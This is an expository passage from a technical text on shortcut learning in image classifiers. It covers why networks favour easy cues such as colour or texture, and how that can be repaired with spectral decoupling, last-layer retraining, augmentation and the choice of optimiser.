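The background weight cannot be above zero when *r* is 1, but it is at least 0.6 when *r* is 0.04. At that weight, reversing the background of a majority image lowers its margin by at least 1.2, so an image with a margin of 1 is misclassified. As the researchers made the background more reliable in training, accuracy on images with reversed backgrounds fell steadily.

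A model may not need the intended cue even for the minority, because it can memorise those examples from irrelevant details. In the two-cue model, a colour weight of 1/3 gives the majority images a margin of 1 and adds 0.11 to the sum of squared weights. The minority images then have a margin of −1 and need another 2 to match the majority. Suppose there are ten of them, and that every image also contains 1,000 random values. The model can multiply the random values of each of the ten images by that image's label, add up the results, and use a scaled version of the total as weights. These weights match each of the ten closely and other images hardly at all, so they can raise the ten margins by 2 while typically shifting the others by about 0.2. Slightly larger weights can make up for those shifts. Memorising the ten images this way adds about 2² × 10/1,000 = 0.04 to the sum of squared weights,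 which brings it to 0.15, compared with 1 for using shape.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that the largest-margin solution can rely more on the shortcut than on a perfectly reliable intended cue. This happens if the shortcut is strong enough, exceptions to it make up less than a tenth of the data, and there are enough random values for each exception. Training for longer then cannot help, because it only brings the network closer to that solution.

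In their experiment, the intended cue had strength 1 and always matched the label. The shortcut had strength 10 and matched the label in 90% of the 1,000 training examples. Each example also had 298 random values. The linear model classified every training example correctly, with a final loss of around 10⁻⁹. On test data in which the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time, the model's accuracy was still below 50% after 50,000 passes through the training data. It correctly classified about 90% of the new examples in which the shortcut matched the label, and about 30% of those in which it didn't. The model had fewer weights than training examples, so this kind of memorisation does not require an unusually large model.

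### Spectral decoupling

Pezeshki and colleagues proposed a remedy that stops the margins from growing without limit. It replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs:

loss = log(1 + e^(−*m*)) + (*c*/2)*m*²

They call it spectral decoupling because the term that links the different directions cancels out of the equations. With *c* = 0.1, the loss for an image is lowest at a margin of about 1.6, and training pushes larger margins back down.

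With the penalty, the lowest loss in the two-cue model with exceptions requires the same margin for every image, which only shape can provide. The model therefore reaches a solution that uses shape alone, instead of approaching it logarithmically. Puli and colleagues prove that equal margins also rule out memorisation in their setting, provided the linear model has fewer weights than training examples. But if colour is always right, every image already has the same margin, and the penalty leaves colour's nine-tenths share in the two-cue model unchanged.

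The measured improvements were large:

| Test | Ordinary training | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, with colour mostly reversed | 23.7% | 68.4% |
| Celebrity photographs, hair colour, worst group | 40.4% | 83.2% |
| CIFAR-10, with small changes designed to mislead the network | 30.1% | 67.7% |

Two of these results need qualifying. On Colored MNIST, the researchers used the test data to choose the strength of the penalty. The resulting network scored 70.0% on its training images, where going by colour alone would score 85%. Someone tuning the penalty for accuracy on held-out images of the same kind would probably have rejected it. For the celebrity photographs, where the worst group was blond men, the researchers used a variant of the penalty that pulls the outputs towards a chosen value for each class. This variant has four settings to tune, and average accuracy fell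 from 94.6% to 91.6%.

The Colored MNIST network trained with the spectral decoupling penalty still used colour. When the researchers blanked out the digits and left only the colour, this network and the ordinary one both classified by colour, and both were right only 9.4% of the time. But the ordinary network predicted with complete confidence, while the penalised one was less confident, so a visible digit could outweigh the colour.

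### A shortcut in front of a harder rule

In these linear models, shape is weaker than colour but no more complicated. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses a case in which the intended rule is harder to compute. Each input is a list of *d* values, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they match. This rule, known as exclusive or (XOR), is a small version of Paren's parity task. The third value is a shortcut that equals the label in a fraction α of the examples. The remaining values are random.

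The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. It sees new examples at every step, so it cannot improve its score by memorising. Training goes through three phases:

1. **Alignment.** Each hidden unit has an input weight for the shortcut and an output weight. If their signs differ, the shortcut weight shrinks, passes through zero and changes sign. This takes very little time.
2. **Rapid growth.** With the signs aligned, a larger output weight speeds up the growth of the shortcut weight, and the reverse, so the shortcut weights grow exponentially. The XOR weights can also grow exponentially, but part of the push on them is smaller by a factor of about √*d*, which leaves them far behind. By the end of this phase the network predicts by the shortcut alone. Majority examples have a margin of about +γ and minority examples about −γ.
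3. **Suppression.** This phase takes up most of the training. The growth rate of the shortcut weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^γ) − (1 − α), so it slows as γ rises. The majority examples now have little weight in the gradient, and the push towards XOR shrinks roughly as e^(−γ). Minority examples still have a large weight, but there are too few of them to make up for it.

The theorem assumes that the minority share, 1 − α, is much smaller than 1/log *d*, so it must shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. It also restricts the learning rate, the number of hidden units, the starting weights and the batch size. Under these conditions, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority group and 0% on the minority group as *d* grows. This result applies at roughly the point in training when the same kind of network would have learned XOR without the shortcut. The theorem does not cover training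 beyond that point.

Only the analysis of the suppression phase requires the minority's share to vanish. If the share stays constant, the shortcut weights and the suppression stop growing when γ reaches ln(α/(1 − α)), which is 2.2 for α = 0.9. LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated this case with *d* = 100. When the minority was large enough, the shortcut weights rose and then fell, and several hidden units began to learn XOR at around step 500. The network eventually classified both groups correctly but retained the shortcut, with some units specialising in XOR and others in the shortcut. More units specialised in XOR when the minority was larger. The researchers describe this evidence as preliminary.

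They also calculated how long XOR would take to overtake the shortcut in a single idealised unit. If γ is at its limit of ln(α/(1 − α)) and the XOR weight starts at *w*₀, the time is

*t* = ln(√γ / *w*₀) / (2α(1 − α)γ)

where *t* is the number of steps times the learning rate. With *w*₀ = 0.01, that comes to 13 when the shortcut is right in 90% of examples, 59 at 99% and 404 at 99.9%. Each tenfold cut in the number of exceptions makes the wait about five to seven times as long, but it becomes infinite only when there are no exceptions at all. The formula is a rough guide for strong shortcuts and should not be used for weak ones. It predicts that XOR does not grow at all when the shortcut is right half the time, although a network learns XOR perfectly well when the third value is useless.

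### How long the suppression lasts

If the shortcut cue is right in every training example, its advantage should be permanent, because no example pushes the model to rely on it less. Many artificial datasets are like this, including the brightened dogs, Scimeca and colleagues' perfectly matched colours and shapes, and Langosco and colleagues' original coin levels. Exceptions in 2% of the coin levels were enough to change the agent's behaviour, which fits this account, although reinforcement learning uses a different loss.

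The shortcut should suppress the intended cue only temporarily if some training examples contradict the shortcut, the intended cue is reliable, and the model cannot easily memorise the contradicting examples. The XOR simulations with a constant minority meet these conditions because the examples are always new. Even then, the suppression can last longer than anyone trains. If the intended cue is itself unreliable, as in Colored MNIST, longer training does not push the model to abandon the shortcut.

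Waterbirds, like many photograph datasets, contains only a few exceptions, and the network trains on the same ones repeatedly. The 56 images of waterbirds on land contain plenty of irrelevant detail to memorise. Longer training greatly improved the worst-group accuracy of Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50, so part of the early failure was temporary. But by then the network had fitted every training image, which left little gradient to correct whatever it had memorised.

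In such cases, more exceptions should help more than extra training, because they also raise the penalty for memorising. In the two-cue calculation, the penalty for memorising ten exceptions was 0.04. By the same rough formula, the penalty for memorising 500 would be 2, twice that for classifying every image by shape.

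## Whether the neglected cue is still represented in the network

A network that ignores shape may have learned nothing about it, or it may compute features that depend on shape but give them little weight in its decision. Both kinds of network answer by colour when the cues conflict, so their answers alone aren't enough to tell them apart. The difference matters because the second fault is much easier to repair.

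The last layer of most classifiers is linear, so it multiplies each feature from the layer below by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a network has one feature for the bird and one for the background, each +1 for water and −1 for land, with weights of 1 and 2. A waterbird on land then scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the network wrongly classifies it as a landbird. Setting the background weight to zero raises the score to +1, which gives the right answer. If the network had no feature for the bird, no choice of weights in the last layer would help. A ResNet-50 with two classes has only about 2,000 of its more than 23 million weights in the last layer, so retraining that layer takes little data or computing time.

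### Linear probes

Researchers use linear probes to test what a layer encodes:

1. They freeze the network's weights.
2. They run a set of images through the network and record the layer's activations.
3. They train a linear classifier to predict a cue, such as shape, from those activations.
4. They test the classifier on new images.

The cues must vary independently in the images used for the probe. If all the squares were red, a probe for shape could succeed by using colour.

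A high probe score also does not prove that the network learned the cue in training. Hermann and Lampinen tested an untrained AlexNet on images of a large letter made of small copies of another letter. Probes on its last convolutional layer identified both the large letter and the small ones with more than 60% accuracy, where chance was 4.3%. Random filters turn different images into different activations, and a probe can use those differences. A probe's score on a trained network therefore shows little about what the network learned unless it is compared with the score for the same network before training.

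A low score is ambiguous too, because the network may encode the cue in a form that a linear classifier cannot decode. A more powerful probe could decode it, but might also compute the cue from other features.

### How training can suppress the harder cue

Hermann and Lampinen used probes to read colour, shape and texture from networks before and after training. When only one of these cues determined the label, training made that cue easier to read and the other two harder, though probes could still read those two better than chance.

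When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, shape, the harder cue, became more difficult to read from AlexNet's last convolutional layer than it had been before training. The same happened to texture, the harder cue when the researchers paired it with shape.

To compare easy and hard cues, the researchers used lists of 32 zeros and ones instead of images. A single linear layer could compute the easy cue from the first 16 values. The hard cue was the XOR of two of the other values. The hard cue matched the label in 90% of examples, and the researchers varied how often the easy cue did. Even when the easy cue matched the label only 80% of the time, a five-layer network relied on it more than on the hard cue. Linear probes could reliably decode the hard cue only from networks that used it.

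Hermann and Lampinen trained small nonlinear networks on the activations to check whether the hard cue had survived in a nonlinear form. These decoders did only slightly better than linear ones. Yet probes could read a single input value from the hard cue's half of the list with about 80% accuracy. If a decoder reads each of the two relevant values correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, it gets the XOR answer right only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A network can therefore keep much of the information about each value but lose most of the information about the rule.

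The researchers also followed training when the easy cue was right only 65% of the time. Before training, probes read the easy cue with about 75% accuracy and the hard cue only at chance. The network learned the easy cue first. As it learned the hard one, the easy cue became less readable and had less influence on the network's answers, but neither measure fell to chance.

### Why simple cues take up more of the representation

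In those experiments, the cues competed to predict a single label. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* removes this competition by training networks with a separate output for each cue. In one experiment, the easy cue was the value of one input and the hard cue was whether the sum of four others was odd. A fully connected network learned to predict both perfectly on new inputs, but the easy cue accounted for much more of the variance in the last hidden layer.

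The researchers measured a cue's share by predicting the activations from the cue's value alone and calculating how much of the total variance this explained. Suppose the easy cue moves the activations to +3 or −3 in one direction, and the hard cue moves them to +1 or −1 in another. The variances are 9 and 1, so the easy cue accounts for 90% of the total. A linear probe could still read both cues without error.

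Part of the gap came from the order of learning, since training the network on the hard cue first narrowed it. There are also more ways to compute a hard cue than an easy one, and a network may represent intermediate steps instead of the final answer. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the network on the hard cue first and also counted the variance due to every combination of the cue's four inputs.

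The imbalance can mislead anyone who studies a network through the directions with the most variance:

- **Principal component analysis** simplifies activations by keeping only those directions. In one network, two directions preserved the easy cue perfectly, but the hard cue stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four.
- **Representational similarity analysis** compares networks by which inputs they treat as similar. Two networks that computed the same kind of hard cue could look less alike than either looked to a network that computed only easy ones.
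- **Sparse autoencoders**, which break activations down into simpler parts, learn by reconstructing the activations. The researchers expect them to favour high-variance cues as well, because errors on the others cost little.

Simple cues do not always dominate a network's representations. In ResNets trained to report the colour, shape and texture of single objects, shape accounted for the most variance, although the networks learned it last. The result changed when the images contained several objects and the task involved comparing them.

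A classifier trained on such activations can inherit the imbalance. When both cues predicted a new label equally well and were highly reliable, new classifiers trained on the fully connected network's activations relied more on the easy one. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, explain why. Training tends towards the largest-margin solution, which minimises

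Σₖ *v*ₖ² / λₖ

where λₖ is the variance of the activations in direction *k* and *v*ₖ measures how much the classifier relies on that direction. With variances of 9 and 1, the same reliance on the weaker direction costs nine times as much.

Their remedy is whitening, which rescales the activations so that all directions are uncorrelated and have the same variance. They tested it on 1,000 simulated examples, in which the shortcut was five times as strong as the intended cue and right 90% of the time. With whitening, worst-group accuracy was almost perfect as long as there were fewer irrelevant values than examples. A linear probe trained on data with a shortcut can therefore neglect a cue that it could easily have used.

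### Shape information in ImageNet networks

Earlier probing experiments showed that the convolutional layers of an ImageNet-trained AlexNet held more information about shape than about texture. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, looked for a different kind of shape information, an object's silhouette. They froze ImageNet-trained networks and trained a small convolutional network on the activations to mark which pixels belonged to an object. They scored the predictions by dividing the area that the predicted and true regions share by the area they cover together, then averaging over categories.

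| ResNet-50 whose activations were used | Object against background | Pixels labelled by category |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 58.0 | 6.0 |
| Trained on ImageNet, then frozen | 79.8 | 61.6 |
| All layers trained for this task | 82.2 | 68.1 |

The frozen ImageNet network performed nearly as well as the one trained for the task. Most of the silhouette information also appeared early in training. After ten of the 90 passes through the training data, the score for separating object from background had reached 97% of its final value.

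But locating an outline is easier than recognising an object from it. When Islam and colleagues tested the ImageNet network on stylised images, it scored 45.7 for separating objects from the background but only 8.5 for labelling them by category. The network still held some information about an object's location but hardly any about its category. Stylised images are unfamiliar to it, which may account for some of the drop.

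In a second analysis, Islam and colleagues estimated how many of ResNet-50's 2,048 late units encode shape and how many encode texture. They showed the network pairs of images with the same shape but different textures, and pairs with the same texture but different shapes, and measured how similarly each unit responded to the two images in each pair. They estimated that 349 units encode shape and 692 encode texture. These figures are hard to take literally, because the method also assigned 276 shape units to the BagNet limited to 9-pixel patches, a network that cannot detect a whole outline.

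### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, turned the linear probe into a repair, which they call deep feature reweighting:

1. Train the whole network on the ordinary training set, with the shortcut in place.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Take a small set of images, preferably ones the network has not seen. Keep every image from the smallest group and an equal number, chosen at random, from each of the others. The shortcut cue now carries no information about the label.
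4. Record the features of these images and rescale each feature to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1.
5. Train a new linear layer on them, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero.
6. Repeat the last three steps with ten random selections of images and average the resulting weights.

On Waterbirds, this raised ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background had been useful on most images. On the celebrity photographs, labelled by hair colour, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%.

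The network's features must already have contained the information needed to recognise birds, because a network that learned all its layers from the balanced images alone reached only 35.6% accuracy on its worst group. Removing the background had a similar effect. When Kirichenko and colleagues showed the original network birds on plain grey, its worst-group accuracy was about 94% without retraining.

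Retraining the last layer helped much less with texture and shape. When the last layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 was retrained on stylised images, the network's shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with 81.4% when all the layers had learned from such images. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs also fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. So the last layer accounts for some of the preference for texture, but much of it seems to come from the features. This fits ResNet-50's low score on visual anagrams.

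### When the repair fails

Some later studies reported that retraining the last layer helped even when the new images had the same shortcut as the training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) traced these gains to differences in group balance between the new images and the training set. When both had the same mix of groups, retraining was no better than ordinary training.

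Some methods improve the balance between groups without using group labels. For example, discarding landbirds from the Waterbirds training set until there are as many waterbirds as landbirds raises the share of waterbirds on land from 1.2% to 2.5%. Hill and colleagues attribute the success of one such method to this kind of hidden balancing.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that very few balanced images may be available when data is scarce and the shortcut is strong. But a few can be enough. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues reached 90.2% worst-group accuracy using balanced images from the training set, even though that set has only 56 waterbirds on land.

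The problem is harder when single features respond to both cues. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, studied photographs of skin lesions. In the training set, 46% of the benign cases had a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant cases did. They pasted patches onto some malignant images to create the missing group for retraining and testing.

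| Group | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Accuracy on the original worst group rose by 21 points, but benign lesions without a patch then became the worst group, so worst-group accuracy improved only from 64.4% to 77.7%. Le and colleagues found units that responded to the lesion when there was no patch and responded to the patch instead when there was one. The last layer has one weight for each such unit, so it can't keep the response to the lesion and drop the response to the patch. The evidence for these units comes from maps of where they were active, and the researchers caution that such maps may be inaccurate.

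After retraining, the network classified both benign and malignant lesions more accurately when they had a patch. This may be an artefact of the experiment. If pasted patches look different from real ones, the new layer could have learned to use the difference to identify malignant cases.

### Why the studies disagree

Hermann and Lampinen found that training could suppress a useful cue, while Kirichenko and colleagues usually found the intended cue intact. Kirichenko and colleagues describe their finding as contrary to the earlier one but accept that this suppression can happen in specially constructed examples. Differences between the experiments explain much of the disagreement.

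One difference is whether the training data contained exceptions to the shortcut. Hermann and Lampinen's paired cues always agreed, so gradient starvation could leave the harder one with little training signal. Kirichenko and colleagues varied the number of exceptions in a five-class version of Colored MNIST, training a small network from random weights:

| Colour matches the label in training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training | After retraining the last layer |
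|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0% | 77.3% |

A network trained without the shortcut scored 94.5%, so the features learned with exceptions in 5% of the images were almost as useful as those learned with no shortcut. With no exceptions, the score was 77.3% (last row). This does not show that the network learned about digits, because an untrained network might also provide useful features.

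Kirichenko and colleagues used a better baseline in another experiment. They placed a 0 or 1 above a second picture, as Shah and colleagues had done, and treated the upper digit as the shortcut. For the baseline, they trained a network on the upper digits alone and then retrained its last layer on the combined images. The earlier layers had not been trained on the lower pictures, but the network reached 92.5% accuracy when those pictures were other digits, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for vehicles.

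When the shortcut was always right, the network trained on the combined images beat this baseline only on the lower digits, where it scored about 99%. On clothing and vehicles, it roughly matched the baseline, so there was no sign that it had learned anything about those pictures. When 1% or 5% of the images were exceptions to the shortcut, it beat the baseline on all three tasks.

Exceptions to the easy cue did not preserve the hard cue in Hermann and Lampinen's experiment with lists of zeros and ones. But the hard cue was also wrong in 10% of examples, and the training set had only 256 examples, so the network might have memorised many of the exceptions.

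The other important difference is pretraining. The ResNet-50 in the main Waterbirds experiments had already learned from ImageNet, which includes dozens of kinds of bird. This probably explains why it could still classify birds on grey backgrounds after training on a version of Waterbirds with no exceptions at all. Kirichenko and colleagues measured how much pretraining contributed by comparing worst-group accuracy after retraining the last layer:

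| How the network learned its features | Waterbirds | Celebrity photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the dataset with the shortcut | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| The dataset with the shortcut only | 53.9% | 85.0% |

On Waterbirds, most of the useful features came from ImageNet. A network pretrained on ImageNet but never trained on Waterbirds came within about four points of the best result, while one trained only on Waterbirds did little better than guessing on its worst group. The researchers attribute this to Waterbirds having only 4,795 images, too few to learn good features from scratch. The celebrity dataset has more than 160,000 training images, about 1% of them of blond men. There the network learned features for hair colour almost as well without pretraining, despite the shortcut.

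## How much comes from gradient descent, from the architecture and from the data

Gradient descent, the network's architecture and its training data all affect which cue a network uses. People often blame shortcut learning on gradient descent, which can lead a network to learn an easy cue first and then neglect a harder one. Researchers can test the effect of each factor by changing it and keeping the others the same. The most direct test of the architecture uses an untrained network.

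### Networks with random weights

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied a small ReLU network with seven inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one output. Each input and the output can be 0 or 1. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible input combinations, so a list of 128 outputs fully specifies the network's function, and there are 2¹²⁸ such lists. They drew random weights up to ten billion times and counted how often each list appeared.

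The probability of the *r*th most common function closely followed 1/(88.7*r*), so the most common one made up about 1% of all draws. If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, and the sample would almost certainly contain no repeats. The common functions were all simple, meaning that a standard compression method could shorten their lists of answers considerably. Different distributions of random weights gave almost the same result. Simple functions were also more probable in a four-layer convolutional network that labelled 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10.

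Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, looked for the parts of a network that produce this preference. Their main measurement has three steps:

1. Draw random weights for a network with two inputs and one output.
2. Calculate the output at every point of a regular grid, which gives a greyscale picture of the function.
3. Split the picture into waves and average their frequencies *k*, weighted by their strengths *a*:

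complexity = Σ *aₖk* / Σ *aₖ*

A picture that combines a wave of frequency 1 and strength 0.8 with a wave of frequency 6 and strength 0.2 has a complexity of 2.0. Two other measures, one based on polynomials and the other on compression, gave closely related results.

| Part of the network | Effect on the complexity of random functions |
|---|---|
| ReLU activation | Keeps it low at any depth and weight size |
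| Tanh, sine or Gaussian activation | Lets it rise steeply with depth and weight size |
| Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | Lower it |
| Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations | Removes the effect of weight size |
| Multiplying activations together, as attention does | Raises it |
| More units per layer | None |

A preference for simple functions is common among networks but not universal. ResNet-50 has both ReLU and residual connections. Gradient descent cannot cause the preference in networks with random weights, because they have not been trained.

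### Training as sampling

To apply their result to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is almost equally likely to reach any set of weights that fits the training data. Under this assumption, training rules out the functions that get a training label wrong but leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged.

Suppose a random network computes a rule with probability 2^(−*K*), where *K* is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and that the colour rule takes 10 bits and the shape rule takes 30. If both rules fit every training image, training is about a million (2²⁰) times as likely to produce the colour rule as the shape rule. On this account, the preference for colour does not depend on which cue the network learns first.

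Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested the assumption in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). For each experiment they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from different starting weights, usually stopping when a network first classified every training example correctly. They counted two networks as having the same function if both gave the same labels to a set of test examples. They then estimated how often random weights that fit the training data would produce each function.

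The two sets of probabilities agreed closely for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, on datasets that included handwritten digits and film reviews. This also held for Adam and three other variants of SGD, with small differences between optimisers. The researchers conclude that SGD is not the main source of the preference for simple functions.

Mingard and colleagues' comparison of trained and randomly sampled networks is better evidence about ordinary accuracy than about shortcuts. If colour and shape agree on every test example, a colour rule and a shape rule give the same labels and count as one function. An optimiser could therefore change which cue a network uses without affecting the comparison. The estimates also rely on an approximation for very wide networks, and all the tasks had two classes. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that Wenzel and colleagues found larger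 differences between the two kinds of network without assuming infinite width.

Stopping at the first perfect training score also leaves out later changes. In the earlier two-cue calculation, colour's share of the margin fell from 50% to 9% after the model fitted every training image. Gradient descent can also reach functions that random sampling would practically never find, such as one that memorises random labels for thousands of photographs.

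Gradient descent does not seem necessary for good generalisation. Chiang and colleagues found that networks with randomly drawn weights generalise well if they happen to fit the training data. Teney and colleagues report that this result holds with a different loss function, but not with an architecture designed to favour all frequencies equally.

### Changing what the architecture favours

If the architecture is responsible, a different activation function should change which cue a trained network uses. Teney and colleagues tested this with images of a handwritten digit next to a coloured band. The network had to output a number between 0 and 1, proportional to both the digit's value and the colour's intensity. Either cue was enough, but colour had a simple linear relation to the answer.

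The researchers trained small fully connected networks with several activation functions φ. They also multiplied the input of each activation by a constant α:

*x* ← φ(α(*Wx* + *b*))

With tanh, sine or Gaussian activations, a larger α makes random functions more complex. At small α, the trained networks learned colour more easily. On a test in which only the digit was informative, accuracy peaked at an intermediate α and then declined. The data and training method were the same, so the architecture can change which of two reliable cues a network learns. But finding the best α requires a test in which colour no longer agrees with the answer.

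In a separate experiment, the researchers started gradient descent from a complex function in an architecture that favours simple ones, but training still did not produce a complex solution. This suggests that the architecture affects training throughout, not just at the start.

### SGD, Adam and Muon

Optimisers differ in how they turn gradients into changes of weights:

- **SGD** changes each weight in proportion to its gradient.
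- **Adam** also divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients, so weights with small gradients move almost as far as those with large ones.
- **Muon** splits the gradient of a whole weight matrix into independent directions and takes an equally large step in each.

The gradient matrix is *G* = *USV*ᵀ, where *S* holds the strength of each direction. SGD subtracts a multiple of *G*, while Muon leaves out *S* and subtracts a multiple of *UV*ᵀ.

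This changes the order of learning in the two-layer linear network described earlier, which had to output colour (strength 3) and shape (strength 1) separately. With ordinary gradient descent, the network had learned only 3% of shape when it had learned 90% of colour. With a simplified version of Muon, the colour and shape outputs both grow as *t*² until they reach their targets. The network finishes learning shape at *t* = 1, when it has learned a third of colour, and finishes learning colour at *t* = 1.73.

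Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, tested whether the choice of optimizer, SGD or Muon, affects the use of shortcuts. They added one bright pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, at a position that depended on the class, so the pixel and the digit each predicted the class perfectly. They trained a small convolutional network with each optimizer, then tested it on images in which the pixel indicated the wrong digit. The predictions of the network trained with SGD matched the digit more often than the pixel, while those of the network trained with Muon matched the pixel more often.

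SGD did better than Muon when the pixel was dim, but Muon did better when the researchers made it brighter. They tested each network on digits without the pixel and compared the best accuracy each reached during training. Their explanation is that SGD concentrates on the stronger cue, which is the digit when the pixel is dim. Muon learns both cues at a similar rate, so it relies more on a weak shortcut but still learns the digit when the shortcut is strong. A single pixel is a simple cue at any brightness, so the result depends on the strength of the cue and not just on the complexity of the rule.

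Adam also did worse than SGD in the original version of this task, whereas Vasudeva and colleagues had argued in 2025 that Adam relies less than SGD on such shortcuts. The pixel's brightness may explain the disagreement. In a version where only 90% or 95% of the training images had such a pixel, SGD did worse than Adam when the pixel was bright enough.

These experiments used small networks that trained in minutes. They also compared each network at the point in training when it scored best on a test without the shortcut, and a designer who did not know about the shortcut could not identify that point. Switching to Adam also did not prevent gradient starvation in Pezeshki and colleagues' experiment. The choice of optimiser can therefore matter, but none of the three is always the safest.

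### Cropping, colour distortion and blur

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith changed the training images and measured the effect on shape bias. They had already found that networks learn shape at least as easily as texture. Their fairest comparison used large letters made of small copies of another letter. AlexNet learned to name the large letter faster, and from fewer examples, than it learned to name the small ones.

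They then looked at how ImageNet training prepares its photographs. The standard method cuts out a random rectangle covering between 8% and 100% of the photograph and enlarges it to a fixed size. A small rectangle may contain plenty of fur but little of the animal's outline, which makes shape a less reliable cue. Using the centre of each photograph instead raised shape bias in all four networks they tested:

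| Network | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, centre crops | ImageNet accuracy, random crops | ImageNet accuracy, centre crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| VGG-16 | 11.2% | 15.8% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% | 76.6% | 70.7% |
| Inception-ResNet | 23.1% | 27.9% | 80.3% | 77.3% |

Centre crops reduced accuracy, probably in part because the network saw the same view of each photograph every time.

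Other alterations make texture or colour less reliable. Applied one at a time to half the training images, noise raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 30.7%, colour distortion to 25.8% and blur to 25.2%. Rotating images by quarter turns had no effect. The gains also added up. Each row of this table keeps the changes from the rows above it:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on sketches |
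|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Alterations in 75% of images | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

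The proportion of shape answers more than tripled, so shape bias did not rise only because the network stopped recognising textures. But most of the improvement on hand-drawn sketches came with the first change, colour distortion. The last two changes raised shape bias by another 13.5 points without improving accuracy on sketches, which is another reason not to treat shape bias as a direct measure of how well a network uses shape.

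### Training objective and architecture on ImageNet

ImageNet's labels might also encourage networks to use texture, since the networks have to distinguish many dog breeds with similar shapes. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith tested this by training networks on tasks that did not use the labels. They then froze the convolutional layers and trained a new classifier on top with labelled images.

| Training objective | Shape bias, AlexNet | Shape bias, ResNet-50 |
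|---|---|---|
| Predict the label | 29.8% | 21.9% |
| Predict how far an image has been rotated | 47.0% | 32.3% |
| Match altered copies of one image (Exemplar) | 29.9% | 14.4% |
| Generate images and encode them (BigBiGAN) | – | 31.9% |
| Match altered copies of one image (SimCLR) | – | 37.0% |
| Predict the label, with SimCLR's alterations | – | 40.4% |

The training objective affected shape bias, but less than these percentages suggest. ResNet-50 gave shape answers for 14.2% of the images when trained on the rotation task, almost the same as the 13.5% when trained with labels. Its shape bias rose because it gave far fewer texture answers. SimCLR distorts colours and blurs images during training, and a network trained on labels with the same alterations had a higher shape bias than SimCLR. That network classified 76.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly, so a higher shape bias does not always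 reduce accuracy.

The architecture had a limited effect too. Among 16 accurate networks trained with the same settings, the more accurate ones tended to have more shape bias. Replacing all of ResNet-50's convolutions with local attention, which weights nearby positions according to their content, lowered its shape bias from 23.2% to 20.2%. Three networks modelled on the primate visual system scored between 14.9% and 36.7%.

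The researchers also trained linear classifiers on the activations of ResNet-50's last convolutional block. These classifiers identified the texture of cue-conflict images with 80.9% accuracy and the shape with 66.2% (chance was 6.25%). Accuracy on shape fell after the next step, which averages the activations over all positions. In AlexNet, it fell through the fully connected layers near the output. The final stages of both networks therefore lose some of the shape information available in earlier layers.

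### How the amount of data changes the choice

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the choice of cue as a problem of data compression. Suppose two people have the same images, but only one has the labels and wants to send them in as few bits as possible. The sender can first describe a rule for predicting the labels and then send whatever is needed to correct its predictions:

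total bits = *L*(rule) + Σ −log₂ *p*(correct label)

Here *L* is the length of the rule's description and *p* is the probability that the rule gives to the correct label. The theory predicts that a network will use the rule with the lowest total. A more complex rule has a lower total only if it shortens the encoding of the labels by more than the extra length of its description.

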